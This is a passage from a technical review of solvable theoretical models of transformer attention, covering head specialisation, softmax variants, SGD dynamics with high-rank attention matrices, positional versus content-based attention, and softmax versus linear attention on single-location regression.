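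Catteau and colleagues later derived the limit for the first direction of a zero-mean signal, taking d to infinity and then η to zero. They analysed gradient flow near zero overlap, so the conjecture for SGD remains open. Their calculation also relates training time to dataset size. Let C be the overlap's growth rate in their units and λ the strength of the weight penalty. When λ and n/d are both large, heads trained on a fixed dataset split at n/(dλ) = 1/C, and under gradient flow they split at rescaled time 1/C. For two heads, five tokens and one direction with ν = 8, the lemma's constants give 1/C ≈ 2.6. In simulations of this case with d = 5,000 and λ = 3, both splits occurred close to this value.

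### Heads that cannot switch off

Splitting creates a new problem because each head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when the head points the wrong way. With five tokens and two opposite heads, for example, the relevant token might score 10 with one head and −10 with the other, while the other tokens score 0. The first head attends almost entirely to the relevant token, but the second gives each irrelevant token a weight of about 0.25. The average of their attention rows is about (0.5, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125), and the loss is 0.31.

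Stronger signals do not solve this problem. The average weight on the relevant token can approach 1 only if every head's weight on it does, and no head can favour both a signal and its negative. The standard softmax therefore has a loss bounded away from zero whenever a set of signals and the set of their negatives both have positive probability (Proposition IV.3).

The proposition makes the same claim for softmax-v, which multiplies each head's output by a learned constant to imitate a value matrix. That claim fails if the constants can be negative. A counterexample adds a third head with zero weights, which attends equally to all five tokens, and multiplies the three outputs by 4/3, 4/3 and −5/3 before adding them. The relevant token then receives 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, and every other token receives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, whichever sign the signal has. A strong signal and small weights can bring the scores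 arbitrarily close to these values. The published proof misses this because it gives every head's response to a sign change the same sign, whereas opposite heads respond in opposite ways. Still, softmax-v performed much like the standard softmax in the paper's simulations, so training may not find such solutions.

Softmax-1 lets a head switch off by adding a term to the denominator. Head h gives token i the weight

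s · exp(w_h · x_i) / [exp(b_h) + Σ_j exp(w_h · x_j)],

where the bias b_h and the common factor s are learned. On a poster about the work, Sagitova and colleagues compare the extra term to a special zero token in the sequence. In the example above, a bias of 5 reduces the wrong head's total attention from 1 to 0.03 and leaves the right head at 0.99. Setting s = 2 makes up for the inactive head, and the loss falls to about 0.0002. The authors prove that softmax-1 can reach zero loss in the limit of very strong signals.

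Bayes-softmax makes the heads compete in a single denominator. The layer's total weight on token i is

Σ_h exp(w_h · x_i + b_h) / Σ_j Σ_h exp(w_h · x_j + b_h).

A head with low scores on every token then contributes almost nothing. The formula comes from the posterior probability that token i is the relevant one when the hidden directions are known. That probability contains an average over all possible values of θ. If θ takes only H values, the average is a sum of H terms, and each head can represent one term. The head's weight vector is the corresponding signal, and its bias is log P(θ) − ‖θ‖²/2. (In Proposition IV.2, the bias is printed as a product of these terms, which does not match the paper's formula for the posterior.) With these weights, the layer reaches the Bayes risk exactly.

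The proposition shows that suitable weights exist, and the evidence that SGD finds them comes from simulations. With five tokens and a signal drawn from four possible directions, trained Bayes-softmax reached the Bayes risk when it had four or more heads. For a Gaussian signal in four dimensions, no finite number of heads is exact, but five came close. The standard softmax nearly matched softmax-1 on signals without opposites, but fell further behind on Gaussian signals as the signal grew stronger. Bayes-softmax has an advantage in all these comparisons because its formula is derived from the process that generated the data.

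Trained layers also contained spare heads, as real transformers do. With eight heads and four directions, removing about four heads did little harm. Removing further heads did more harm with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax than with the standard softmax, which suggests that the remaining heads had more distinct roles in those two variants.

### Handwritten digits

To test the theory beyond Gaussian signals, Sagitova and colleagues used 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They subtracted the average image from each one, multiplied the result by 0.3 and added it to the noise in one of five 784-pixel patches. The layer, which had ten heads, had to return the patch with the digit.

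Under the standard softmax, every head learned a blend of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned clearly distinct digits. Bayes-softmax and softmax-1 both reached lower errors than the standard softmax. Consistent with the theory, each digit's rescaled specialisation time concentrated at its own value over 100 runs as the initial weights shrank. The test uses real images for the signal, but it keeps the Gaussian noise, the single relevant token and the simplified layer.

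Sagitova and colleagues list further limits of their model, which has one layer, no output projection (the matrix that recombines the heads' outputs) and no residual path carrying the input around the attention. In a real transformer, relevant and irrelevant tokens may lie in different subspaces, so value matrices, output projections or feed-forward layers could filter out some of the noise from idle heads. They also point out that redundant heads are asymptotically harmless in in-context regression, although heads emerge in stages there too. The staged emergence is therefore more likely to carry over to other models than the harm from redundant heads.

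## One-pass SGD when the attention matrix has high rank

Each head in the previous model has one vector of d weights. The query-key matrix S of an ordinary head can have up to d² independent entries, and if its rank grows with d, no fixed number of hidden directions can describe it. Xu and colleagues solve one-pass SGD for this case. The population risk still depends on only a few numbers, but they are not enough to describe how it changes during training. The way a layer builds S from its weights also affects whether SGD can escape an uninformative initialization.

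### Why the risk stays simple

In an attention-indexed model, the tokens enter the loss only through scores of the form x_iᵀ S x_j/√d. The loss may contain several such matrices S, such as a student's and a teacher's, but their number and the sequence length L stay fixed as d grows. The tokens are Gaussian, with correlation C_ij between positions i and j.

If S has rank one, say S = √d vvᵀ for a unit vector v, a token's score with itself is (v · x)², which is never negative. If S instead has d eigenvalues of size 1, half of them positive and half negative, the score is a sum of d independent terms divided by √d, so it is close to Gaussian. Xu and colleagues prove that all the scores become jointly Gaussian if each matrix's largest singular value is negligible compared with its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The theorem does not cover matrices with a few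 dominant directions.

The proof uses cumulants, which are combinations of moments. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above second order are zero. Here, a cumulant of order m ≥ 3 is a sum of traces of products of m matrices. The norm condition bounds each trace by the product of m − 2 factors that tend to zero and two that stay bounded.

The mean score between positions i and j is C_ij √d ⟨S⟩, where ⟨A⟩ denotes Tr(A)/d, the average eigenvalue when A is symmetric. The covariances depend on ⟨SS′⟩ and ⟨SS′ᵀ⟩ for each pair of matrices S and S′. Means and covariances determine a joint Gaussian, so the risk is a function of finitely many traces.

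This also holds for stacked attention layers without feed-forward networks. Substituting the first layer's output into the second layer's scores produces terms with effective matrices such as VS and VSVᵀ, where V is a value matrix of the first layer. With H heads per layer, each second-layer head has (1 + H)² effective matrices, or 81 for eight heads. The training results cover a simpler case, in which SGD trains each S separately.

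### Why training needs the whole spectrum

In tied attention, S = WWᵀ has a trace of order d. At d = 400 and ⟨S⟩ = 1, the mean score of a token with itself would be 20, so after a softmax every token would attend almost only to itself. Xu and colleagues subtract this mean from the scores, which ordinary attention does not do.

With a fixed teacher matrix S*, the risk then depends on ⟨S²⟩, ⟨SS*⟩ and ⟨S*²⟩. On average, SGD moves S along

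dS/dt = −2a S² − b(SS* + S*S) − (λ/2) S.

Here a is the derivative of the risk with respect to ⟨S²⟩, b is half its derivative with respect to ⟨SS*⟩, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The time t is the number of steps times the step size, multiplied by 4/d. Every change in S passes through W, which is why S multiplies each term. Multiplying the equation by S* and taking traces gives

d⟨SS*⟩/dt = −2a⟨S²S*⟩ − 2b⟨SS*²⟩ − (λ/2)⟨SS*⟩.

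The right side contains traces of three matrices, the equations for those traces contain traces of four matrices, and so on without end. Xu and colleagues prove that SGD follows this infinite hierarchy of equations as d grows, for step sizes up to a small constant divided by d log d.

One of their examples shows that the extra traces are not a bookkeeping accident. It has one token, no weight decay and a loss equal to the squared difference between the student's and teacher's scores. If S* is the identity, each eigenvalue u of S evolves separately:

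du/dt = 4u − 4u².

A student's positive eigenvalues converge to 1, and its zero eigenvalues stay at 0. Suppose one student starts with half its eigenvalues at 0.5 and half at 1.5, and another starts with a fifth at 0 and the rest at 1.25. Both have ⟨S⟩ = 1 and ⟨S²⟩ = 1.25, so both start with a risk of 0.5. The first student's risk falls to 0, while the second's falls only to 0.4. Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that no fixed, finite set of variables that depends continuously on the initial spectrum can reproduce every trajectory.

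A numerical solution has to truncate the hierarchy by setting all traces of more than M matrices to zero. Under strong weight decay, the resulting error shrinks exponentially in M. Xu and colleagues compared truncations with SGD for two tokens, softmax attention and squared loss, at d = 400 with a step size of 0.01, batches of 512 and no weight decay. Agreement visibly improved as M increased, though they give no error values.

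The proof of the exponential bound covers less of training than it seems to. Its condition on λ makes weight decay outweigh all other terms in the equation for ⟨S⟩, so the student eventually shrinks to zero instead of matching the teacher. Xu and colleagues remark that without this condition the constants would generally depend on the length of the run. Their own example suggests a worse problem. If every eigenvalue starts at 0.5, the exact solution is u = ½ + ½ tanh(2t), and the truncation gives its Taylor polynomial of degree M − 1:

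| Time t | Exact u | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 6 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 2.30 | −1.15 |

The Taylor series converges only up to t = π/4 ≈ 0.79, and after that a higher cut-off makes the prediction worse. Truncation is therefore well suited to the early phase, when the student first aligns with the teacher. Xu and colleagues mention a possible alternative to the hierarchy based on the resolvent, a function that encodes a matrix's whole spectrum. This might connect the training dynamics more directly to the changing spectra of the attention matrices.

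### Tied attention compared with direct optimisation

Two unrelated matrices with positive traces have a positive ⟨SS*⟩, so this number does not show that the student has learned anything. Xu and colleagues instead use

p = ⟨SS*⟩ − ⟨S⟩⟨S*⟩.

To find how p starts to grow, split each matrix into a multiple of the identity and a part with zero trace: S = ⟨S⟩I + S₀ and S* = ⟨S*⟩I + S*₀. Then p = ⟨SS*₀⟩. An uninformed student has ⟨S₀S*₀⟩ = ⟨S₀²S*₀⟩ = ⟨S₀S*₀²⟩ = 0, which independent Gaussian weights satisfy in the limit. Multiplying the equation for dS/dt by S*₀ and taking the trace removes the S² term and the weight decay. In the mixed term only the identity part of S contributes, and it gives

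dp/dt = −2b ⟨S⟩ ⟨S*₀²⟩ at t = 0.

The last factor is the variance of the teacher's eigenvalues. ⟨S⟩ is positive because WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. So unless b is zero, p leaves zero immediately, at a speed that does not shrink with d. Weak recovery takes a fixed amount of time t, or order d² log d samples at the largest step size the theorem covers. The logarithm comes from the limit on the step size, which is needed to control the noise. SGD does not spend a long time growing a tiny overlap, so it avoids the plateau that can occur when learning a single hidden direction.

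Whether b is zero depends on how similar the student's and teacher's scores are at the start. If both matrices come from independent d × d Gaussian weights with variance 1/d, then ⟨SS*⟩ = 1 and ⟨S²⟩ = ⟨S*²⟩ = 2, so the scores have a correlation of 0.5 before training, compared with about 1/√d for random single vectors. This correlation comes from the identity component the matrices share, which scores two tokens by their dot product. Xu and colleagues show that, for squared loss, this positive correlation makes b strictly negative for any non-constant activation when the student and teacher have the same activation and initial scale.

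Direct optimisation, in which SGD updates the entries of S directly, does not have this initial advantage. Its equations close on finitely many traces, but a random S has ⟨S⟩ = 0 and zero correlation with the teacher. If b vanishes for every such uninformed state, the student learns nothing detectable within any fixed multiple of d² log d samples. In simulations with one token at d = 400, both methods learned a target with a linear activation, but only the tied student learned targets with the activations h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

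The equations of Xu and colleagues support the view that this advantage comes mostly from the starting trace, a narrower explanation than the built-in architectural bias they describe. If direct optimisation started at the identity plus noise, its scores would also correlate with those of a tied teacher, and it would escape on the same scale. If the teacher had zero trace, the tied student would lose its initial correlation too.

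The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because the negative result covers only runs of order d² log d samples. If the sample counts of Ben Arous and colleagues carried over to a vector with d² entries, direct optimisation might need only another factor of log d for h_2, but about d⁴ samples for h_3. This is only an analogy, because the entries of x_i x_jᵀ are not independent Gaussians.

### Untied attention learns in two phases

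Transformers use separate query and key matrices, so the trace of S = UVᵀ need not be positive. Xu and colleagues track the mean score m = Tr(S)/√d. When different positions are uncorrelated, m affects only each token's score with itself, so it sets how strongly each token attends to itself.

The value of m can change quickly because raising it by 1 requires adding only 1/√d to each diagonal entry of S, which is too little to affect ⟨SSᵀ⟩ or the overlap with the teacher in the limit. At the largest allowed step size, m settles after order d log d samples, while the overlaps take order d² log d. For d = 1,000, that is about 7,000 samples versus 7 million, ignoring constants.

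During the fast phase, m moves down the gradient of the risk towards a local minimum, while the other traces stay frozen. The slow phase starts from this new value of m. Whether the student finds the teacher on the d² log d scale depends on the derivative of the risk with respect to their overlap, evaluated at that value.

For one token and the loss ½(σ(Z_1) − σ*(Z_2))², where Z_1 and Z_2 are the student's and teacher's scores, this derivative has a simple form. Price's theorem equates the derivative of a Gaussian average with respect to a covariance with the average of the mixed second derivative. Here that average is −E[σ′(Z_1)σ*′(Z_2)]. At zero overlap the scores are independent, so a sufficient condition for weak recovery is

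E[σ′(Z_1)] E[σ*′(Z_2)] ≠ 0.

For example, a linear teacher with mean score zero has factor 1. A student with σ = h_2 + h_3, whose score starts as a standard Gaussian, has factor 0 at first, so nothing drives the overlap to grow. But the risk initially has slope E[σσ′] = √3 in the student's mean score m, so SGD lowers m to about −0.55. There the student's factor is about −0.41, and the student can learn the teacher in the slow phase.

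A student with σ = h_2 alone would stay at m = 0, because the symmetry of h_2 keeps the student's factor at zero there. If the teacher uses h_2 and has a mean score of zero, the teacher's factor is zero, and no change to the student can make it nonzero. Simulations at d = 800 with batches of 4,096 agree with this analysis. The linear activation developed an overlap quickly, h_2 more slowly and h_3 more slowly still. Untied attention therefore does not escape automatically as tied attention does, and targets with a high information exponent can again produce a plateau.

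These one-token tests involve no competition between tokens, because a softmax over one score always equals 1. The theorem for untied attention allows several tokens, but it assumes strong weight decay, a risk that is strongly convex in m near the path, and slightly different initial scales for U and V.

Xu and colleagues assume that all coordinates of a token are equally variable, arguing that S can absorb any other covariance. This holds for the risk, but changing coordinates also changes the path SGD takes. They leave open the joint training of queries, keys and values in deep networks, the longer timescales set by the information exponent, and training on a fixed dataset.

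### Quadratic networks

A quadratic network has one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Its output is proportional to xᵀWWᵀx, so it is tied attention with one token and a linear activation, apart from the subtracted mean. Two groups outside EPFL have recently solved its training, which gives the high-rank results some independent support.

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) let the number of hidden units grow in proportion to d and train on a fixed dataset with n proportional to d². With unlimited data and no weight decay, their equation becomes dW/dt = 2(S* − WWᵀ)W, which gives exactly the equation for S in the one-token example of Xu and colleagues.

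With finite data, the same samples recur at every step, so the evolution of the weights also depends on their past values and on noise from the dataset. Martin and colleagues derive equations for these dynamics using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. They, too, believe that no finite set of variables can replace the full matrix during training.

If the memory of early training fades and there is some weight decay, the student ends up where it would if it had trained on the teacher matrix plus Gaussian noise. A few scalar equations then give its error, and they closely matched simulations at d = 100. The student converges slowly, with its average squared distance from the end point falling as t⁻³ if it is wide enough and only as t⁻¹ if it is narrower. Unlike one-pass SGD, training on a fixed dataset can overfit, and in some simulations the test error fell and then rose.

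The plateau returns when the number of hidden units stays fixed as d grows. ⟨S⟩ averages over d eigenvalues, of which only a fixed number are non-zero, so it tends to zero, and the initial speed of tied attention therefore does too. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) solve one-pass SGD with a fixed number of hidden units in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*. The overlaps between units now form a closed system. A student with six units and a teacher with three need 39 numbers, and the resulting equations matched simulations at d = 10,000. With 1,000 units each, the same description would need 1.5 million numbers.

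The student's units first adjust their lengths, and then their overlaps with the teacher grow exponentially from small random values. If the step size grows in proportion to the student's width, the timescale for escaping the plateau depends only on the teacher's width. For a teacher with three units and initial overlaps of about 0.01, the formula of Bocchi and colleagues predicts that the loss falls by 10% at rescaled time 1.05 with three student units and 1.02 with six. Extra units barely shorten the plateau when the width stays fixed as d grows, but a width proportional to d removes it. Neither theory describes the transition between these two regimes.

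The final weights also depend on the initial weights. Rotating the student's units among themselves leaves WWᵀ unchanged, so whenever the teacher has more than one unit and the student has at least as many, a continuous family of weights has zero loss. Bocchi and colleagues show that SGD with small steps and noiseless labels converges to the weights in this family closest to its initial weights. Two runs can therefore learn the same matrix S with different hidden units, which need not match the teacher's in either run.

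## Attention by position or by content: lowest loss versus where SGD ends

An attention layer can weight tokens by their position (positional attention) or by their content (semantic attention). In *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model*, Cui and colleagues calculate which kind has the lowest loss on a fixed dataset. Arnaboldi and colleagues use another solvable model to calculate which kind one-pass SGD reaches. For some targets, SGD reaches the kind with the higher loss.

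### The solution with the lowest loss

The tied low-rank layer of Cui and colleagues, which has rank one in the main example, returns weighted averages of the tokens and their positional encodings. The target averages the tokens with the attention matrix

T = (1 − ω) softmax(content scores) + ωA.

The content scores depend on a hidden direction, and A is a fixed matrix. The target's attention depends only on content at ω = 0 and only on position at ω = 1. The main example has two tokens with opposite encodings, ω = 0.3, and a matrix A that gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other.

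When n grows in proportion to d, the relevant order parameters of the empirical risk minimiser are the content overlap m and the positional overlap e. Their equations have a positional solution, with m = 0, and a content solution, with e = 0. The positional solution has the lower training loss until n/d reaches a critical value, where the lowest-loss weights jump to the content solution. The critical value rises with ω, because a larger ω weakens the content signal and more data is needed to detect it.

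This order likely arises because the layer already contains the encodings and needs almost no data to use them. But the hidden direction has d unknown entries, and an estimate from too few samples is mostly noise.

Cui and colleagues also trained a purely positional model, a linear layer that multiplies the sequence by one L × L matrix. With two tokens it has only four parameters, so a dataset of order d samples is effectively unlimited for this model. The model learns the average of the target's attention matrix, which in the main example puts about 0.57 of each token's attention on itself.

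In the main example, this simple model outperforms the attention layer as long as the layer's best solution is positional. The layer's scores always depend partly on content, because they include the tokens' own projections on the encoding direction, which vary randomly between sequences. The attention layer outperforms the simple model only above a second critical value of n/d. In every setting the paper tested, this value was at least as large as the first, so the layer outperformed a fixed pattern only once its best solution had become content-based.

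These heuristic equations assume that a message-passing algorithm converges, and they may have other solutions. Cui and colleagues found no solution with a lower training loss, but did not rule one out.

The main simulations used d = 1,000, with 24 random datasets per point and 5,000 full-batch gradient steps. The results agreed well with the predicted losses and overlaps. However, gradient descent started at the positional encoding below the critical value and at the hidden direction above it, and the hidden direction is unknown in practice. The runs therefore confirm that the two minima exist and have the predicted losses, but they do not show that training would reach them without such a start.

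An appendix reports 140 runs from random weights at n = 2d, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. At d = 100, these runs could end at either minimum. At larger d, they reached the content minimum less often than the positional one, and many reached neither.

The switch is fairly robust to changes in the layer, at least when training starts near the two solutions. Correlated tokens or separate query and key weights raised the critical number of samples, while a trainable value matrix changed little. A rank-two layer can represent both directions, and when one column started at each solution, it did about as well as the better of the two pure starts.

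### Where SGD ends

Arnaboldi and colleagues used nearly the same target for two tokens, but trained the layer by one-pass SGD from random weights. Their layer has to reproduce the attention matrix rather than the averaged tokens. This changes little, because the error in the averaged tokens reduces to the error in the attention weights, as in the multi-head model. A larger difference is that the weight vector has a fixed length, so e² + m² can be at most 1.

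The target's positional part is now the softmax of a matrix with a² on the diagonal and −a² elsewhere. The alignment a sets how strongly each token attends to itself: the weight is 0.88 for a = 1 and 0.62 for a = 0.5. In the limit of small steps, SGD follows the population risk downhill in e and m. Depending on ω and a, there are six regimes:

| Minima of the population risk | Lowest minimum | Where SGD ends |
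|---|---|---|
| Positional only (for example ω = 1, a = 1) | Positional | Positional |
| Both | Positional | Positional |
| Both (for example ω = 0.67, a = 1) | Content | Positional |
| Content only | Content | Content, after first moving towards the positional direction |
| Both | Content | Content |
| Content only (for example ω = 0, a = 1) | Content | Content |

In the third regime, SGD ends at the worse minimum. The reason is visible in the shape of the risk near the starting point. Exchanging the two tokens changes the sign of e but leaves the target unchanged, so the risk has no mixed term in e and m. (The paper's appendix lists the mixed derivative as non-zero, which this symmetry rules out.) Evaluating the remaining second-order terms numerically for a = 1 gives

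R ≈ R_0 − (0.331ω − 0.133) e² − 0.220 (1 − ω) m².

Each overlap grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its coefficient. The two coefficients are equal at ω ≈ 0.64, the transition that Arnaboldi and colleagues predict. Above this value the steepest direction is positional, and for large d the positional overlap outgrows the other.

These coefficients depend only on the risk near the start, not on which minimum is deeper. At ω = 0.67, the risk is about 0.26 at the start, 0.20 at the positional minimum and 0.17 at the content minimum. One sentence in a figure caption of the paper swaps the two minima, but the main text agrees with these values. By the same calculation, the positional minimum becomes the lower one when ω exceeds about 0.74. For a = 1, SGD therefore goes to the worse minimum when ω is between about 0.64 and 0.74. When a is below about 0.72, the content direction is steeper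 at the start for every ω below 1.

Arnaboldi and colleagues tested the transition with 64 SGD runs at d = 1,000 for a range of ω. The share of runs that reached the content minimum fell gradually from high to low near the predicted value. The change was even more gradual in 25 runs at d = 100, and they expect it to become a sudden step as d goes to infinity.

The growth rates explain why the step is so slow to appear. At ω = 0.67, the content overlap m grows at 82% of the rate of the positional overlap e. If both start at 1/√d and keep these rates, then when e reaches 1, m is about 0.5 at d = 1,000 and still about 0.3 at d = 1,000,000. Near the transition, random differences in the initial weights can therefore still decide the outcome at realistic dimensions.

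In the fourth regime, SGD first moves almost all the way to the positional direction, stalls in a flat region there, and then moves to the content minimum. The loss curve would show a long plateau at an intermediate value, although the positional solution is not a minimum.

The two-minimum picture also depends on how the target combines position and content. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe a variant that adds the encodings to the tokens inside the target's softmax, instead of adding a fixed pattern to its output. The best solution then moves smoothly from content to position as ω grows, with no transition. They leave simulations of this variant to future work.

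The result of Cui and colleagues thus supports the claim that, with more data, the lowest-loss solution changes from attention by position to attention by content. SGD may not make the same switch, because a run that has settled in the other minimum can stay there. Arnaboldi and colleagues describe where training ends, but only for fresh samples and very small steps. Neither theory covers SGD started from random weights on a fixed dataset.

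A third exactly solved attention model, from *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025), also has worse local minima. At one of them, the layer confuses the direction that marks the relevant token with the one that determines the label.

### Position and content in trained transformers

Small transformers can have several good solutions too. Cui and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward network to count how often each token occurs in a sequence of 15. By setting some weights to zero and freezing them, they obtained one network that attended by position and one that attended by content. Both had test accuracy above 99.8%. They then unfroze all the weights, added a little noise and trained for 100 more epochs. Both networks kept their mechanism, and their weights moved a distance of about 0.5, compared with about 160 in the original training.

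*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the initial weights can steer which mechanism a network learns. Its two-layer transformers reached near-zero loss on a sorting task with one of two mechanisms, and those that did not use the second attention layer to sort failed on longer sequences. The result shows again that a low training loss does not identify the mechanism, although the choice here is not between position and content.

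The variety of the training data can matter, as well as its amount. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences with ℓ filler tokens, a trigger, an output token, ℓ more fillers and the trigger again. The model must then repeat the output token. Because the two runs of filler are equally long, the output token is always at position ℓ + 2 of 2ℓ + 3, so a layer can find it by position alone. The layer can also use an induction head, a content-based mechanism that looks for the token after the earlier trigger. Both methods are perfect on the training data, but only the induction head works when the two runs differ in length.

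Kawata and colleagues proved which method a one-layer transformer learns after one large gradient step on its value matrix and one on its query-key matrix. If q_ℓ is the probability of gap ℓ, the outcome depends on

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

The layer learns the induction head when R is below a threshold of order 1/N, where N is the number of different triggers. Above a second threshold of the same order, it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. R is 1 when the gap is always 10, 0.14 when gaps are spread evenly from 10 to 19, and 0.04 when they range from 10 to 99.

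Each gap strengthens attention to a different position, so varied gaps dilute the positional signal. Every example with the same trigger strengthens the same content match, but more triggers dilute that signal. The threshold exists even with unlimited data. More samples with the same gaps would not produce the switch that Cui and colleagues found, because here the positional solution already fits the training distribution perfectly. Each input token already includes the identity of the previous token, which a real transformer has to obtain from an earlier layer, and this simplification favours content. Kawata and colleagues saw a similar transition in synthetic experiments with standard training.

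Some networks move from positional to content-based attention during training. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a group of first-layer heads attended to the same default position for every input at step 400. From step 800 onwards, they attended to wherever the relevant codeword had appeared. At step 4,000, four of these heads gave the codeword's position 42 to 95 times the attention a uniform head would, compared with at most 18 times for the other heads in the layer. The closest solvable regime is the detour, in which training reaches the positional solution and later leaves it. In a deep network, though, a head may also switch because other layers have changed.

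Such a switch does not always happen. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small transformers learned to rely on a fixed position as a shortcut. Generalising required displacing that shortcut, which happened in 77% of runs with two layers, two heads and strongly imbalanced data. Dataset size matters in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), where models trained on little data with early stopping came close to predictors that use only the most important positions. This resembles the positional solution at small n/d, but the alternative in that task was to use additional positions rather than content.

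In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define the two behaviours in full-size language models by exchanging tokens. A head is positional if its scores stay with the positions, and symbolic if they move with the tokens. They prove that a head can be close to both only if its scores are nearly equal for all tokens. They measured heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families on prompts that pair names with colours, 256 pairs at a time.

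These models use rotary encodings, which rotate parts of each query and key at different frequencies as the position changes. Symbolic heads used mostly low frequencies, and positional heads used moderately high ones. Real heads can therefore use separate components for position and content. In the rank-one models, a single vector has to handle both, which makes the competition between them sharper.

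Whole models also use both position and content. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine language models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They copied internal activations from one prompt into another so that retrieval by position and retrieval by content would produce different answers. In Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters and lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on two mechanisms that use the words themselves. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms agreed 95% with the language models' predictions. Position here means a group's place in the list, which many heads and layers may compute together, so the results do not show how any single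 head uses position and content.

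## Finding the relevant token: softmax and linear attention compared

A layer that attends by content has to find the relevant tokens. Marion, Berthier and colleagues isolated this problem in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, and later papers used it to work out what softmax contributes. In most of these models, softmax has a large advantage over simpler activations, although part of this advantage comes from how theorists generate the data.

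### Single-location regression

In the original task, one token at a random position has a mean of √(d/2) times a hidden direction k*. All other tokens are standard Gaussian noise. The label is the relevant token's dot product with a second hidden direction v*, plus noise, so the learner needs k* to find the token and v* to read it. (In the multi-head version of Sagitova and colleagues, the label is the token itself, so there is no v* to learn.)

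A linear regression on the flattened sequence fails because the relevant position keeps changing. Marion and colleagues instead study a layer that outputs

Σ_i erf(λ k · x_i) (v · x_i),

where erf is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1 and λ sets its steepness. Take d = 400, L = 10, λ = 0.1 and a noise variance of ½ in the relevant token. Leaving out the label noise, their formulas give this layer a risk of 0.11 at the true directions. The best linear regression has a risk of 0.47, and always predicting zero has 0.50.

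The layer works without a softmax because the signal is strong. At d = 400, the relevant token's projection on k* is about 14, while the other projections have a typical size of 1. *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers* (Dohmatob, 2025) derives the exact population risk for softmax attention with very strong signals, using the random energy model, a statistical-physics model of sums of exponentials of Gaussian variables. It also proves that, under broad conditions, gradient descent converges to the true directions.

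### Softmax and linear attention at moderate signal strength

In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues reduce the signal to a size that does not grow with d. They study two versions of the task:

- In the spiked version, the relevant token is shifted by √ν along the hidden direction, where ν is the signal strength.
- In the maximum-correlation version, all tokens are pure noise, and the relevant one is drawn with probabilities given by a softmax of ν times their projections on k*. At infinite ν, it is always the token with the largest projection.

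The layer scores each token with a vector k, turns the scores into weights a_i, and outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' projections on a vector v. Its population risk depends on seven order parameters: the overlaps of k and v with k* and v* (four numbers), the lengths of k and v, and their overlap with each other. Three of these measure only confusion between the two roles: k with v*, v with k*, and k with v. Setting them to zero leaves four order parameters and the risk

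E[1 − 2m_v a_rel + (m_v² + R_v²) Σ a_i²].

Here a_rel is the weight on the relevant token, m_v is the overlap of v with v*, and R_v is the size of the rest of v. The overlap of k and the size of the rest of k affect the risk through the weights. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.

Softmax attention can reach the Bayes risk exactly. The Bayes-optimal prediction given k* and v* is the average of the tokens' projections on v*, each weighted by the probability that its token is the relevant one. In the spiked task, Bayes' rule makes this probability proportional to exp(√ν χ_i), where χ_i is the token's projection on the hidden direction. Softmax attention produces these weights when k = √ν k*, and it produces the corresponding weights in the other task when k = νk*.

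Duranthon and colleagues prove the match for data in which the log-odds between two tokens are proportional to the difference between their projections. The match would fail if the relevant token's noise had a different variance, because the token's norm would then also help to identify it, and a softmax of linear scores does not use the norm.

Linear attention replaces the softmax by a_i = 1 + score_i. In the spiked task, let k = m_k k*. The average weight on the relevant token is then 1 + m_k√ν, and the squared weights add up on average to L + 2m_k√ν + m_k²(L + ν). With the best m_v, the risk is

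1 − (1 + m_k√ν)² / [L + 2m_k√ν + m_k²(L + ν)].

The risk is lowest at m_k = √ν(L − 1)/L, where it equals L(L − 1)/[L² + ν(L − 1)]. With three tokens and ν = 4, the best m_k is 4/3 and the risk is 6/17, or about 0.35. The table compares this minimum with the risk for softmax. The softmax values in the first two rows come from integrating the Bayes-risk formula numerically.

| Task | Linear attention | Softmax |
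|---|---|---|
| Spiked, L = 3, ν = 4 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Spiked, L = 3, ν = 16 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Largest projection, L = 3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Largest projection, L = 10 | 0.66 | 0 |
| No signal, L uniform on 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

As the signal grows, the linear risk falls only as L/ν, while the softmax risk falls exponentially. (The paper prints the linear rate as L/((L − 1)ν), which disagrees with its own exact formula for L > 2. Its appendix also gives the softmax rate as e^(−ν/2), but irrelevant scores fluctuate too, which makes it e^(−ν/4). Neither slip affects the comparison.)

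The gap between softmax and linear attention widens with the sequence length L. Linear attention needs ν to be much larger than L. Under softmax, the relevant token's exponential is about e^ν and the others add up to about L e^(ν/2), so the relevant token dominates once ν exceeds 2 log L. At L = 10,000, the softmax threshold is a shift √ν of about 4.3, whereas linear attention needs a shift of about 300 to reduce its risk to 0.1.

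### Exponential growth and normalisation

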